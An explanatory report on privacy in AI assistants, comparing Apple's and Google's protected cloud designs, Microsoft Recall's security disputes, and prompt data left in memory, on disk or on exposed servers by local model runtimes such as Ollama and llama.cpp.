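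The important difference is that an iPhone checks a server itself, by comparing the server's software with a public log, while a phone using Google's design relies on a chain of Google's internal systems. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), written for the security company NCC Group, traces that chain. The phone encrypts the request with a public key built into its software. A Google service called Keystore holds the matching private key and uses it only for a server with a valid authorisation. Another Google service, Borg Prime, issues that authorisation after checking the server's attestation. The phone can therefore tell that Borg Prime approved the server, but it has to trust that the check was sound.

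Google paid for the review, which took ten consultants a total of 100 working days. They found several flaws, including one that might let an attacker identify users from the timing of traffic through the relay. They rated it hard to exploit, and Google replied that the volume of other people's traffic would hide any one user. The consultants concluded that Google had robustly limited the risk from outsiders and rogue employees. Google could still expose user data if it decided to "as a whole organization", for example by having Borg Prime authorise a modified server that copied requests elsewhere. In that case, only the hidden network address would protect a particular person.

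The review did not assess the AMD technology behind the enclaves or the apps that control what the phone sends, both of which matter a good deal to the phone's owner.

Google publishes digests of its server software, which are short codes that change if any part of the software changes. A digest lets someone confirm that two copies are the same, but doesn't show what the software does. At launch, Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence and to expand their access to the software itself. Apple's design required the company to publish its server software from the beginning, which makes the design more open to outside scrutiny than Google's.

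### What the user still has to trust

Anderson and colleagues argue that some trust is unavoidable. A chip needs access to the data it processes, so its designer could build in a way to copy that data. Some methods can compute on encrypted data, but running a modern AI model this way would take millions to billions of times more computation than the simple tasks these methods can handle now. Their argument is about Google, but it applies equally to Apple, which designs both its server chips and the phone that checks them.

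Apple and Google require their users to trust somewhat different things. An iPhone owner has to trust that Apple's server chips accurately report what software they are running, that the phone checks those reports, and that capable researchers read what Apple publishes. For requests that go to Google Cloud, the owner also depends on hardware from Google, Intel and Nvidia. A Pixel owner has to trust that Google will not choose, or be forced, to misuse its authorisation system. To copy requests by changing its server software, Apple would have to put the altered version in a public log, or iPhones would not send requests to it. Google could do something similar by changing internal systems that outsiders can't see.

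Both designs handle the problem that arose in the New York Times case much better than an ordinary chatbot does. If they work as described, their servers hold no old conversations that a court could order a company to preserve. The phone may still hold them, since Siri keeps a history on the device. With Siri AI, conversations in the Siri app also sync to the owner's other Apple devices under end-to-end encryption. Apple cannot read the synced copies, but someone with access to the owner's unlocked iPad can read them.

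### A store of facts on the phone

To answer questions about someone's life quickly, an assistant may build a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between people, places and events. From the clinic messages and a calendar, it might record that the owner is a patient at the clinic, has an appointment on Tuesday and has told a sister but not a manager. These facts were already on the phone, but linking them creates a file that an intruder can copy in seconds and understand without reading years of messages.

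Such a store needs protection even if it never leaves the phone, because thieves, malware, a partner who knows the passcode or police who seize the phone could access it. Like other derived data, it can remain after the owner deletes the messages it came from. Converting text into lists of numbers for searching doesn't solve the problem. Chung and Badhe note that researchers have shown these numbers preserve much of the original meaning.

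On October 7, 2026, Google announced AISeal, a protected area for this kind of data on Android. *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, 2026) explains that AISeal runs in a protected virtual machine, a separate computer simulated in software. A small program beneath Android keeps the virtual machine's memory sealed off from the rest of the phone. Google designed AISeal so that an attacker who takes over Android completely still can't read what is inside.

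The vault can hold an encrypted database of personal information, a language model, and the assistants that use them. An assistant could look up the owner's appointments and summarise them inside the vault, then pass only the answer back to Android. The database is further along than the model, and Google says future work with AICore will let models run in the vault. Until then, a model in AICore presumably has to read the personal information outside the vault.

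AISeal protects the collected data better than it protects the original sources. Messages from a clinic, for example, remain in the messaging app, where an attacker who controls Android could read them, though combining them with data from other sources would take more work. Such an attacker could also see the answers that leave AISeal's vault. The vault must answer anyone the phone accepts as its owner, so it offers little protection against a partner who knows the passcode.

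### What the 2026 audit found

Chung and Badhe's audit is the broadest comparison of these systems so far, though it covers only what the companies have documented. They identify six ways an assistant can harm privacy even if its model runs locally. Most of the examples below come from their case of an assistant that prepares someone for a meeting and offers to send a follow-up email.

1. Access expansion: the assistant can read much more than the task needs. It searches files, notifications and the clipboard when the owner asked only about one document.
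2. Context assembly and collapse: the assistant mixes parts of life that the owner keeps apart, for example by searching work and personal mail together.
3. Inference amplification: the assistant works out something that no single source reveals. A calendar location, the tone of an email and a draft document could together imply a labour dispute.
4. Persistence and secondary use: the assistant records that its owner is handling a sensitive personnel matter, and the note survives long after the meeting.
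5. Actionable disclosure: the follow-up email includes a confidential detail from the calendar.
6. Governance drift: a later update lets the assistant remember more, without meaningful review or a fresh decision by the owner.

They then scored each system from 0 to 3 on five measures. A policy statement alone could earn at most 1. A score of 2 required evidence of how the feature behaves in use, and 3 required enforced controls backed by logs and by tests repeated after updates. These are the scores for the phone systems, from a version of the paper whose sources date from May 2026:

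| Measure | Apple's local model, as offered to apps | Requests to Private Cloud Compute | AICore and Gemini Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on what it reads | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Limits on mixing contexts and drawing inferences | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Control of what it keeps | Undocumented | 2 | 2 |
| Control of tools and fallback | Not applicable | 2 | 1 |
| User control and oversight of changes | 1 | 2 | 1 |

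The tools-and-fallback row deserves the least weight because another version of the paper leaves it undetermined for every system. The second row is more informative, since no audited system, including Microsoft's Recall, scored above 1 for restraint in mixing contexts and drawing inferences. Running a model locally does not limit either practice.

Chung and Badhe work for Google but show no obvious sign of favouring it, since Apple's server system scored higher than Google's AICore. A bigger limitation is that they assessed only a narrow part of each system. The AICore score leaves out whatever the app stores afterwards, and the Private Cloud Compute score leaves out how the phone chooses what to send. Neither score would reflect an assistant picking up the sister's message along with the clinic's. The May documents also predate Siri AI, which reads far more of the data on the phone than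 an app that sends the local model a paragraph to summarise.

Chung and Badhe suggest tests of how the products actually behave. A tester could delete an email and check whether the summaries and index entries made from it are deleted too, or plant a private fact in one app and see whether it appears in an unrelated answer. Repeating the tests after each software update would show whether the protections last.

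## Microsoft Recall and the stored record of the screen

Recall is a Windows 11 feature that takes a picture of the screen every few seconds and lets the computer's owner search the pictures later. Unlike the phone assistants in the previous section, which draw on particular apps, Recall keeps whatever the owner looked at, which could include the clinic's message, the sister's reply and a bank page open beside them. It does this on the computer itself, so it's a good test of how much local processing protects people when the software also stores what it reads.

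### How Recall records the screen

Recall runs only on Copilot+ PCs, which have an AI chip that can perform at least 40 trillion operations a second. According to Microsoft's *Manage Recall*, Recall periodically takes pictures of the screen, called snapshots, while its contents are changing. If it took one every five seconds, an eight-hour day of constant activity would produce 5,760 snapshots.

Recall indexes its snapshots because there are too many to look through one by one. It extracts the text from each snapshot and converts the text and images into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning. Someone can then search for "the letter about my blood test" without remembering its wording. Recall also stores the time of each snapshot, the title of the window and how long the owner spent in each app.

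The record can go back months. Recall gets 25 GB of space by default on a computer with 256 GB of storage, and 150 GB on one with a terabyte or more. The preview version described in *Manage Recall* had no default time limit and deleted the oldest snapshots only when it ran out of space. Owners can set a limit, pause the recording or delete parts of it.

Microsoft says it receives no snapshots, and that saving and analysing them requires no internet connection. The company may still collect some diagnostic data, depending on the owner's settings. An owner can also select something in a snapshot and look it up online, which sends the selection to a search engine.

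### The 2024 preview and the redesign

Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024 and initially planned to turn it on by default. Security researchers ran an early version and found that any program on the computer could read its database. Alexander Hagenah released a tool, TotalRecall, that extracted and displayed the contents. "The database is unencrypted. It's all plain text," he told WIRED (*This Hacker Tool Extracts All the Data Collected by Windows’ New Recall*, 2024). Windows encrypts the disk on these computers, which protects the data if someone steals the machine while it is off, but not from software running while the owner is logged in.

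Another researcher, Kevin Beaumont, tried ordinary data-stealing malware against the preview. Microsoft's security software took more than ten minutes to deal with it, and by then the Recall data was "already long gone" (Beaumont, quoted in Willison, 2024).

Microsoft changed its plans before Recall reached ordinary customers. In early June it said that it would keep Recall off unless the owner turned it on, and within days it restricted the release to volunteers in its Windows Insider testing programme. That preview began in November 2024, according to Voss's chronology. Microsoft made Recall generally available on Copilot+ PCs in April 2025.

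By then it had rebuilt most of the security. Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) describes these protections:

- Recall is opt-in, and owners can remove it from Windows entirely. Each person with an account on a shared computer has to opt in separately, as Microsoft's *Privacy and control over your Recall experience* explains.
- Recall encrypts every snapshot, as well as the index, and a security chip protects the keys.
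- Decryption and searching happen in an enclave, which is closed even to administrators.
- Before opening Recall, the owner has to sign in through Windows Hello with a face or fingerprint. A PIN works as a fallback once Recall is set up, and the authorisation expires after a while.
- A filter tries to avoid saving passwords, national ID numbers and credit card numbers.

Recall's filter for sensitive information has the most obvious gaps. gHacks' *The revised Recall on Windows 11 is still recording information* (2024) describes a test in which the filter worked at two online shops but missed card numbers typed into a custom web form. The BL:UF's *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster* describes an August 2025 test by The Register in which Recall left out bank account and routing numbers but saved the pages showing the balance and deposits.

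Better software might fix those mistakes. It wouldn't help much with the clinic's message, because a filter that looks for card numbers and passwords wouldn't normally block a conversation about someone's health. Owners can exclude particular apps and websites, but Microsoft warns that parts of an excluded site may still appear in a snapshot, for instance when another page embeds them. Recall is a clear example of what Chung and Badhe call persistence, because the snapshot remains after the owner's reason for opening the page has passed.

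### The 2026 findings and Microsoft's ruling

In March 2026 Hagenah reported a weakness in the redesigned version to Microsoft, and later published a tool called TotalRecall Reloaded to demonstrate it. Once the owner has signed in, the enclave releases the snapshots in readable form to an ordinary program that displays them. Other software running under the same user account can get them from that program without administrator rights. Hagenah did not break the encryption or the enclave, and praised both.

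Windows Central's *The vault is solid, the delivery truck is not* adds that the access can continue long after the owner has stopped using Recall. It also reports that, without a sign-in, the tool can copy the most recent snapshots, read some details about the database and delete the whole record.

Beaumont tested the current version separately and reached a similar conclusion on March 11, according to CSO Online's *Microsoft’s Windows Recall still allows silent data extraction* (2026). Beaumont also reported that no antivirus or company monitoring software raised an alert.

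Microsoft closed Hagenah's case on April 3, 2026, and ruled that this was not a vulnerability. Thurrott's *Microsoft Denies a New Recall Security Vulnerability Claim* quotes Microsoft as saying that the behaviour "operates within the current, documented security design of Recall". PC Gamer's *Cybersecurity experts raise the alarm over Windows Recall again* reports that David Weston, a Microsoft vice president for security, said the time limit on each authorisation and a limit on repeated queries reduce the harm.

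The reasoning rests on how Windows works. As Tech Brew's *Is it time to recall Windows 11?* (2026) explains, Windows intentionally lets programs interact with one another, and antivirus software depends on this. Microsoft also publishes the criteria it uses to decide which reported flaws to fix. Two of the boundaries that it promises to defend matter here:

- Code outside an enclave must not be able to read data inside it "if not explicitly shared". Recall shares snapshots with the display program on purpose, so Hagenah's tool doesn't cross this boundary.
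- An "unauthorized" program must not be able to read another program's data. Hagenah's tool does read another program's data, so the ruling only works if every program running as the owner counts as authorised.

That second reading is normal for Windows, but someone tricked into installing malware would find it a strange use of the word.

Microsoft had also been fairly open about the design. Its 2024 description says that Recall's display runs outside the enclave and is "untrusted". The same document says that the sign-in "restricts attempts by latent malware trying to 'ride along'" with the owner, yet Hagenah demonstrated this kind of attack. Microsoft can defend the word "restricts", because the malware has to wait for the owner to sign in or get the owner to do so, but most readers would have expected stronger protection. *Manage Recall* says that users must confirm their identity before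 accessing snapshots, which is even harder to reconcile with the copying of recent snapshots without any sign-in.

### What malware could take with and without Recall

Both sides roughly agree on what the tool does, but they disagree about what has failed when malware running as the owner reads the snapshots. Microsoft's side says the security of the whole computer has failed. Such malware can already open the owner's files, record what they type and take its own pictures of the screen, so it seems unfair to blame one feature for failing to withstand it. Hagenah's side blames Recall because it collected the material and came with a promise to guard it against this kind of intruder.

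One way to test these answers is to compare what the same malware could collect from a computer with Recall turned on and from one with it turned off.

| What the malware wants | Without Recall | With Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Files and emails still on the computer | Can copy them | Can copy them |
| What the owner does after the infection | Can record it | Can record it |
| A web page the owner read two months ago | May find the address in the browser's history | Can get a picture of the page as the owner saw it |
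| A message that has since disappeared or been deleted | Usually finds nothing | Can get a picture, unless a filter blocked it |
| How the owner carries out a rare task, such as a large payment | Has to wait for the owner to do it again | Can look up the last time |

In the first two rows, Recall makes no difference and Microsoft's answer is right. In the others, Recall gives the intruder access to records of past activity that the computer would not otherwise have kept. Suppose an owner turns Recall on on March 1, malware gets in on June 1, and antivirus software removes it an hour later. The malware can record an hour of activity on the screen even without Recall. If the owner uses Recall and opens it during that hour, the malware can also access up to 92 days of earlier activity.

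Copying all the pictures might take longer than the intruder has. At an upload speed of 20 megabits a second, 25 GB would take nearly three hours:

25 GB × 8 = 200,000 megabits; 200,000 ÷ 20 = 10,000 seconds

Recall extracts the text from the screenshots it saves. That text is more practical to steal than the screenshots because it takes up far less space and is easier to search.

The last row of the table matters most to businesses. Shortly after the announcement, Krebs on Security (2024) quoted the podcaster Patrick Gray, who pointed out that intruders first try to "figure out how someone did their job". Thieves who attacked central banks through the SWIFT payment network had to record screens to learn how transfers worked. If Recall had already stored a history of the screen, intruders would not have to wait to collect one.

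Recall reveals little extra about someone who never deletes an email and stays logged in to everything, but much more about someone who uses disappearing messages, or who reads about a medical condition in an ordinary browser window and then clears the history. So Microsoft may be applying its own rules consistently when it says there is no vulnerability, but Recall still makes the same infection considerably worse for some users.

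There is little evidence so far that criminals have exploited Recall. GeekWire's *One year after its rocky launch, Microsoft’s Windows Recall* (2026) states that malicious hackers have already written code to copy snapshots, but it describes no actual theft. Hagenah expects attacks on particular people before any large-scale attacks, because the feature is opt-in and needs special hardware.

Hagenah also thinks Microsoft could block the demonstrated method fairly easily by giving the display program stronger protection. A lasting fix would be a bigger job because it would require displaying snapshots without passing readable data to an unprotected program. PC Gamer suggests that a complete fix would probably require reworking the foundations of Windows. TechRadar's *Huge changes are coming to Windows 11 privacy* reported in August 2026 that Microsoft is introducing separate permissions for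 every app, which may be part of that work. Whether this helps depends on whether the permissions stop one program from reading another's data or only control access to things like the camera and the owner's files.

### People who never chose Recall

Thurrott argues that anyone worried about Recall can leave it off, which works for the computer's owner but not for people who send the owner messages. If the owner's sister sends a message about a test result, Recall saves a picture of it when the owner reads it on a PC with Recall turned on. She can't change a setting to prevent this, and she has no way of knowing it happened. Even if she had set the message to disappear after a day, the owner's messaging app would delete it on time but Recall could keep the picture for months. In Nissenbaum's terms, Recall has changed the conditions under which she shared the message with the owner.

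Apps could protect people like her if they could keep themselves out of snapshots. In April 2025, Beaumont found that Microsoft still gave them no way to do this, according to Pixel Envy's *Microsoft Is Bringing Recall Back to Windows*. Signal, the encrypted messaging service, found a workaround the following month, according to Schneier's *Signal Blocks Windows Recall* (2025). Windows lets video companies mark a window as copyright-protected, which makes screenshots of a film come out blank, and Recall doesn't store windows marked this way. Signal began marking its own window like this by default on Windows 11.

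Signal's block also stops people from taking ordinary screenshots of their chats, and Signal warned that it could interfere with screen readers and magnifiers used by people with poor sight. Users can turn it off for these reasons, but this exposes their friends' messages to Recall again. The block works only if Windows respects the mark, and a reader commenting on Schneier's post pointed out that Microsoft could change this. According to Windows Central, the Brave browser and the ad blocker AdGuard have introduced their own blocks.

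### Assistants and end-to-end encryption

Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, objects more broadly to any assistant with access to everything on a device. At the South by Southwest conference in March 2025, she described an assistant that finds a concert, buys the tickets, puts the date in a calendar and tells the user's friends. To do this, it would need access to the browser, a payment card, the calendar and the messaging app, with permissions close to full control of the device. She expected that a model capable of this would have to run on a company's servers. She said such an assistant would break the "blood-brain barrier" between apps and the operating system.

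End-to-end encryption protects messages as they travel between devices. Once a message arrives, Signal's app can still delete it on schedule. But if the operating system reads the message too, the message's secrecy also depends on the company that makes the operating system and on anyone who can get into that system's records. Signal can do very little about either, however good its encryption is.

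The best reply is that encryption has never protected a message from its recipient, who could always take a screenshot or show the screen to a colleague. A local assistant also gives nothing readable to the outsiders that end-to-end encryption is supposed to keep out. The computer's owner has to opt in to Recall, can exclude any app from the snapshots, and sees an icon when it is saving them. Someone who forgets things easily may find such a record extremely useful, and it would be odd for their friends to be able to veto it.

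The strong claim that assistants undo encryption altogether is wrong for an assistant that stays entirely on the device. Whittaker was partly right to expect that the work would move to servers, since Siri AI sends some requests to Apple's protected servers.

The reply is weaker on consent. A friend who takes a screenshot has decided to keep that one message, whereas Recall keeps everything it isn't told to skip, and most people will never review the list of excluded apps. The person on the other side of the conversation has no control over that list. Signal had to use a tool made for films because apps had no official way to exclude themselves from Recall. Providing one would solve much of this problem with little inconvenience to the owner, who could still override it.

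### Partners, employers and investigators

For most people, a partner is a more likely intruder than a hacker. Tech Newsday's *Microsoft's Recall feature raises new security concerns despite overhaul* (2026) warns that anyone who has the device and knows the fallback PIN could open the record, and couples often know each other's PINs. With Recall, a partner can search for a name and see conversations that the owner deleted weeks ago, whereas a computer without it would show only what is still there. According to Chipp.in, the record can also be opened through remote-desktop software, so the person looking may not need to be in the room. The separate opt-in for each account doesn't protect a family that shares one account, because whoever turns Recall on does so for everyone who uses that account.

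Microsoft has restricted employers more tightly. On company-managed computers, Recall is absent by default. Administrators can make it available, but they can't start saving snapshots for an employee or view them. They can limit how long Recall keeps snapshots, to between 30 and 180 days, and exclude apps and websites. In April 2026, Microsoft began letting them block snapshots of documents that their company has labelled as sensitive (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft's *Policy CSP WindowsAI* also includes a policy on exporting snapshots.

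These limits are real, but they apply only to Recall's own controls. An employer can pressure staff to opt in, and an administrator who can install software on an employee's computer could in principle install something that works like Hagenah's tool. The same administrator could more simply install a screen recorder, but Recall's stored record would also cover the period before anyone thought of watching the employee.

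Some organisations see the record mainly as a liability. The University of Pennsylvania's security office warned in April 2025 of "substantial and unacceptable" challenges and urged its administrators to disable the version then available. The BL:UF raises the risk from old laptops, which companies sell or recycle under procedures written without a screen history in mind. Encryption should reduce this risk, provided that the keys stay locked in the security chip.

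A searchable history of the screen would be valuable to the police and other forensic examiners. They can't just remove the disk and read it, because the encryption keys depend on the computer's chip and the owner's sign-in, so they would probably need the owner's face, finger or PIN. The published findings are more about how the record could mislead them. iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability* notes that an ordinary program could delete Recall's data without a sign-in, which could hamper an investigation. A missing record therefore wouldn't show that the owner had destroyed it.

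### How many people use it

Nobody outside Microsoft seems to know how many people have turned Recall on. GeekWire reported in April 2026 that fewer than 10% of Windows 11 PCs could run it, and since it is opt-in, the share using it must be smaller. Microsoft has given it to its own employees. The number of users matters less for people who appear in other people's records, because a single friend using Recall can record what they send.

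Microsoft put Recall under review in early 2026, after complaints about how much AI it was adding to Windows. By October it was testing Project Pantheon, an app that saves only the content a user selects and does not record the screen automatically (Huculak, 2026, *Microsoft’s Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs*). An owner could still save the sister's message in such an app, but would have to choose to. Meanwhile, the idea behind Recall has spread to other computers. In August 2026 OpenAI added Computer History, a feature that remembers what people do on their computers, to ChatGPT on the Mac. Windows Central's *Mac users can now let ChatGPT remember their computer activity* compares it to Recall.

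## Models people run on their own computers

Apple, Google and Microsoft decide what their assistants read and keep. People who would rather decide for themselves can download an open-weight model and run it on a laptop with a program such as Ollama, LM Studio or llama.cpp. This is the most complete way to keep AI local. Ibrahim and colleagues monitored Ollama's connections over 205 runs and recorded no attempts to contact an outside server. Ollama says it doesn't see prompts or data when people run models locally. It also offers cloud models, which users can turn off in the settings.

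The prompt still passes through several pieces of software on the laptop, and some of them keep it.

### What each layer does with a prompt

Suppose the phone's owner copies the clinic messages to a laptop and asks a local model to summarise them. The request goes through these layers:

1. The chat window takes the text and any attached documents, and often saves the conversation. LM Studio and Ollama both have their own chat windows, and people also use Ollama from a command line or through other apps.
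2. A local server receives the request and unpacks it. Other programs on the laptop can normally use the same server.
3. A template puts the text into the format the model learned in training, with standing instructions and markers showing who is speaking.
4. The engine splits the text into tokens and computes the answer. Ollama and LM Studio both build on llama.cpp for this. The engine stores its intermediate results in a cache so that it doesn't have to process the whole conversation again for each new token.
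5. The software turns the model's output back into text and passes it to the chat window.

The downloaded model is a file of parameters and settings. It doesn't save or send anything by itself, so any copies of the clinic messages come from the software used with it.

### The four boundaries

In September 2026, Ibrahim and colleagues divided this path at four points they call boundaries and assumed a different kind of access at each.

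| Boundary | What they tested | Assumed attacker | Whom it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Whether a malformed model file can break the software that loads it | Someone who supplies the file | Anyone who downloads models |
| Lifetime | Whether the prompt stays in memory after the answer | Another program under the same user account | Anyone, including one person on one laptop |
| Persistence | Whether the software writes the prompt to disk | Another program under the same user account | Anyone, including one person on one laptop |
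| Isolation | Whether one user of a server can learn about another's prompts | Someone with a valid key to the server and no other access | Mainly people who share a server |

They put a new random marker in each prompt, checked that it wasn't already in the memory or files they planned to search, and looked for it there after the model had answered. Each marker had 122 random bits, or about 5 × 10³⁶ possible values, so an accidental match is practically impossible and a marker found later must have come from that prompt. They used four models with 4 to 14 billion parameters.

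Ibrahim and colleagues gave llama.cpp deliberately damaged model files, then used an automated tool to try more than 12 million variations over 24 hours. None of the files crashed the program or loaded successfully. The researchers point out that a finite test can't rule out other flaws.

### Copies left in memory

After a single request, 13 or 14 readable copies of the prompt remained in the program's memory. Ibrahim and colleagues used a debugger to trace them to ordinary processing. The software copies the prompt as it unpacks the request, fills in the template and moves growing text into larger blocks of memory. It then releases the old blocks for reuse, but their contents remain until something overwrites them.

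Copies of a prompt can stay in memory through many later requests. When 12 users took turns on one server, the prompts of 11 of them were still in memory at the end, in 110 copies totalling about 10.8 MB. On a personal laptop, all the prompts would come from one person, but a question about a test result asked in the morning could still be in memory in the afternoon.

Ibrahim and colleagues then modified the software to wipe some of the places where prompts collect. This reduced the number of copies from 110 to 78 and their total size by 69%, but the prompts of 11 of the 12 users were still recoverable, because one surviving copy is enough. Wiping the engine's cache changed response times by less than 0.6%, so speed wasn't the obstacle. To make prompts unrecoverable, the developers would have to find every place where the software copies them.

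Moving part of the computing to a graphics card didn't solve the problem either. Nine markers were still in the computer's main memory ten seconds after a request. After the server shut down, Ibrahim and colleagues found none in the memory they examined. They didn't establish whether the physical memory chips still held the data, but quitting the program at least removes the easiest way to get it.

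An attacker also has to be able to read that memory. These tests used Ubuntu, which by default lets an ordinary program read another program's memory only if it started that program. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (Murtuza, 2026) notes that Ollama's Linux installer creates a separate user account for the server, which adds another barrier. Malware with administrator rights could get past both.

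### Copies left on disk

Files on disk are easier to reach and survive a restart. The version of LM Studio that Ibrahim and colleagues tested wrote prompts to a plain-text log by default, and the researchers could still recover those prompts days later. When they turned off a setting called `logSensitiveData`, restarted the program and repeated the test, they found no markers in the files they searched. They found none from Ollama even with its default settings.

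Murtuza's forensic study found more, partly because it covered other ways of using the programs. Murtuza installed LM Studio, Ollama and llama.cpp on clean Windows and Linux systems, entered ten prompts in each, shut the systems down normally and searched copies of the disks.

- From LM Studio, Murtuza recovered all ten prompts and all ten answers, with their times and the name of the model.
- Ollama had saved all ten prompts typed at its command line, but not the answers. It did not save prompts that other programs sent through its server, which probably explains why Ibrahim and colleagues found nothing.
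- With llama.cpp the result depended on how the user entered the prompt. The system's command history contained prompts typed as part of the command that started the program. Prompts typed after it had started left nothing on disk.

LM Studio saves conversations as chat history, which most users probably want, and turning off the log would not remove them. Some of its other files are less obvious. According to Murtuza, LM Studio can keep text extracted from attached documents, and copies of the documents may remain after the user deletes the chat. Someone who attached a letter from a clinic could delete both the original and the conversation and still have a copy on the laptop.

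These files hold much less than Recall's database because they cover only what someone typed or attached, but they could be just as revealing about a particular worry. Murtuza writes that prompt histories can be "more revealing than a private diary". Murtuza's study assumes the suspect has not used full-disk encryption, which would protect the files if someone stole the laptop while it was off.

Murtuza also suggests that a suspect's choice of llama.cpp could indicate technical skill and awareness of forensic methods, because the program leaves so few traces. Investigators should be careful with that inference. People also choose llama.cpp because it is fast and free, and some don't want a record of their medical questions.

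### When several people share a server

The most serious faults Ibrahim and colleagues found affect shared servers. A family, a laboratory or a small firm might run a model on one powerful computer and let everyone connect to it.

The llama.cpp server can save a conversation's cache and reload it later if the operator turns this feature on. The server checks that a user has a valid key, but not that the saved conversation belongs to that user. As a result, one user could restore another's conversation in all 200 trials.

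The intruder could then ask the model to continue the conversation. The models repeated the other user's secret marker in 126 of the 200 trials. Gemma and Qwen repeated it every time, Nemotron in half of its 50 trials and Phi-4 in only one. Phi-4's lower rate offered little protection, since the intruder had already obtained the saved conversation.

Response times can also reveal information about prompts, even when conversations aren't saved. When two prompts begin with the same text, the server can reuse work from the first and start answering the second sooner. Qwen took an average of 47 milliseconds to begin its answer when the server had recently processed the same opening, and 1,150 milliseconds when it had not. An outsider can therefore guess how someone's prompt began, send that text, and use the delay to judge whether the guess was right.

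Ibrahim and colleagues measured the signal with a statistic called AUC:

AUC = the chance that a randomly chosen request with a new opening takes longer than one with a reused opening

An AUC of 0.5 would mean that an observer could learn nothing from the timing. The AUC was 1.0 for all four models in tests with 50 requests of each kind, both on the same computer and over a real internet connection. In simulations, it stayed at 1.0 when network delays varied by around 100 milliseconds, but at 500 milliseconds it fell to between 0.85 and 0.93 for three of the models.

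The signal can only confirm a guess, so to learn that someone had asked about the clinic, an attacker would have to guess how the prompt began. This is most feasible with standard forms and templates, where only a name or a diagnosis changes. In principle, a program on a single person's laptop could use the same method, because it can usually send prompts to the local server too.

### How a private server becomes public

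Some of these servers are open to the whole internet. Ibrahim and colleagues searched Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, on July 4, 2026. They found 32,723 reachable Ollama servers and 1,221 running llama.cpp.

Other counts range from about 10,000 to 300,000 servers, largely because they measure different things. For *Ollama in the Wild* (2026), Xu, Li and colleagues scanned the internet almost every day for a year. *Silent Brothers* reports on a 293-day scan by SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys. An earlier Censys scan, reported in *Ollama Drama*, found about 10,600 servers, of which 1,500 answered a test prompt. The highest figure comes from *Bleeding Llama* (2026), by the security company Cyera.

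| Source | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Ollama servers listed by Shodan on July 4, 2026 | 32,723 |
| Xu and colleagues | Ollama addresses that answered on February 13, 2026 | 16,059 |
| Xu and colleagues | Ollama addresses that answered at least once in a year | 152,137 |
| SentinelLABS | Ollama hosts seen at least once in 293 days | 175,108 |
| Cyera | Estimate of exposed Ollama servers, May 2026 | About 300,000 |

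The one-day counts are a better guide to how many servers an attacker could reach at any moment. Over a quarter of the addresses Xu and colleagues found appeared on only one day, and half appeared on five days or fewer. The same computer can also be counted more than once if its address changes.

Xu and colleagues checked only Ollama's usual port, the numbered channel it uses for connections. Censys found more than 25% of servers on other ports. If that share still applied in February 2026, the total that day would have been around 21,400 (16,059 ÷ 0.75). That would explain part of the gap with Shodan's number, and growth over the next five months may explain some of the rest.

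It is easy to expose an Ollama server to other computers. Ollama listens by default at 127.0.0.1, an address that only programs on the same computer can reach. Someone who wants to use the model from a phone or another computer can change the `OLLAMA_HOST` setting to 0.0.0.0, which makes Ollama accept connections from every network the computer is on. Online tutorials often recommend this change. Cyera's statement that Ollama accepts such connections by default is true only of some installations. According to Xu and colleagues, the usual instructions for running Ollama in Docker, a system for packaging software, open it this way without the user changing the setting.

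Ollama's local server has no built-in password check, so anyone who can connect to it can use it. A home router will usually block connections from the internet, though other people on the same wifi can still connect. A rented cloud server often has a public address and no router in front of it, so running Ollama there with the same settings can open it to anyone on the internet.

This may be why so many of the exposed servers seem to be in data centres. Xu and colleagues could classify 43% of addresses by their registered names. Of these, 57% belonged to cloud and hosting companies and about 22% to home or telecom connections. SentinelLABS found a larger home and telecom share, at 32% under one classification and 56% under another. In both studies, cloud servers are a substantial part of the total, so the headline figures are not counts of exposed laptops.

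An open server lets strangers run, list and delete its models, but it doesn't automatically show them its owner's chats. SentinelLABS reports that over 48% of hosts advertised the ability to use tools, and warns that strangers could ask a connected model for private documents. That figure probably overstates the danger. With Ollama, a separate program usually carries out the tool requests, so a server can advertise the ability without being connected to any documents.

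### Bleeding Llama

A flaw that Cyera disclosed in May 2026 did let strangers obtain prompts from exposed servers. The attack took three steps, none of which required a password:

1. The attacker uploads a model file that claims to contain more data than it does.
2. The attacker tells Ollama to make a new model from it. Ollama reads past the end of the supplied data and copies whatever comes next in memory into the new model.
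3. The attacker tells Ollama to send the new model to a server that the attacker controls.

According to Cyera, the stolen memory could include users' prompts, conversation histories and secret keys. Prompts left in memory are therefore a bigger problem than on a computer that accepts no outside connections, because the attacker doesn't have to run anything on the victim's machine.

The flaw also limits what can be concluded from the clean result for the integrity boundary. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their 12 million tests on llama.cpp's code for reading model files, but this flaw was in how Ollama converts them. The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026) reports that it affected versions before 0.17.1. The study used a later version, 0.20.5.

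Security fixes help only if people install them. For each of five earlier Ollama flaws, Xu and colleagues tracked the addresses running versions that predated the fix. By the end of their scan, only 0.43% to 2.90% had upgraded at the same address, while 30% to 65% had disappeared. Some owners may have upgraded and moved to a new address, so the true share of upgrades could be higher. But the most common version over the year dated from 2024, which suggests that many people set up a server and then forget about it.

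### Reading an answer through the processor

Another program can sometimes work out what a local model wrote without opening the model's files or memory. It uses a side channel, which is information that leaks from how a computer does its work. The packet sizes that reveal the topics of cloud chats are one example. In *Detokenization Leaks*, Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026) used another, the processor's cache, which is a small, fast store for recently used data.

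A model produces tokens as numbers, and the software looks up each number in a table to find the matching text. Different tokens are in different parts of the table, so looking them up disturbs different parts of the cache. The spying program fills the cache with its own data, then times how long that data takes to read back after a lookup. Data that is slow to read back shows which part of the cache the lookup disturbed. The program can also detect when the lookup code runs, so it can measure at the right moment.

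The cache in question has 64 sections. A token's section is roughly:

section = (token number × size of a table entry, modulo 4,096) ÷ 64, rounded down

One of the models tested has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so about 500 tokens share each section on average. A program trained to name the token from a single reading was therefore right less than 1% of the time. A sequence of readings contains much more information because only some combinations of tokens make sensible sentences, and Weiss and colleagues trained a language model to find those combinations. Older mobile phones guessed words in a similar way from keys that each carried three or four letters.

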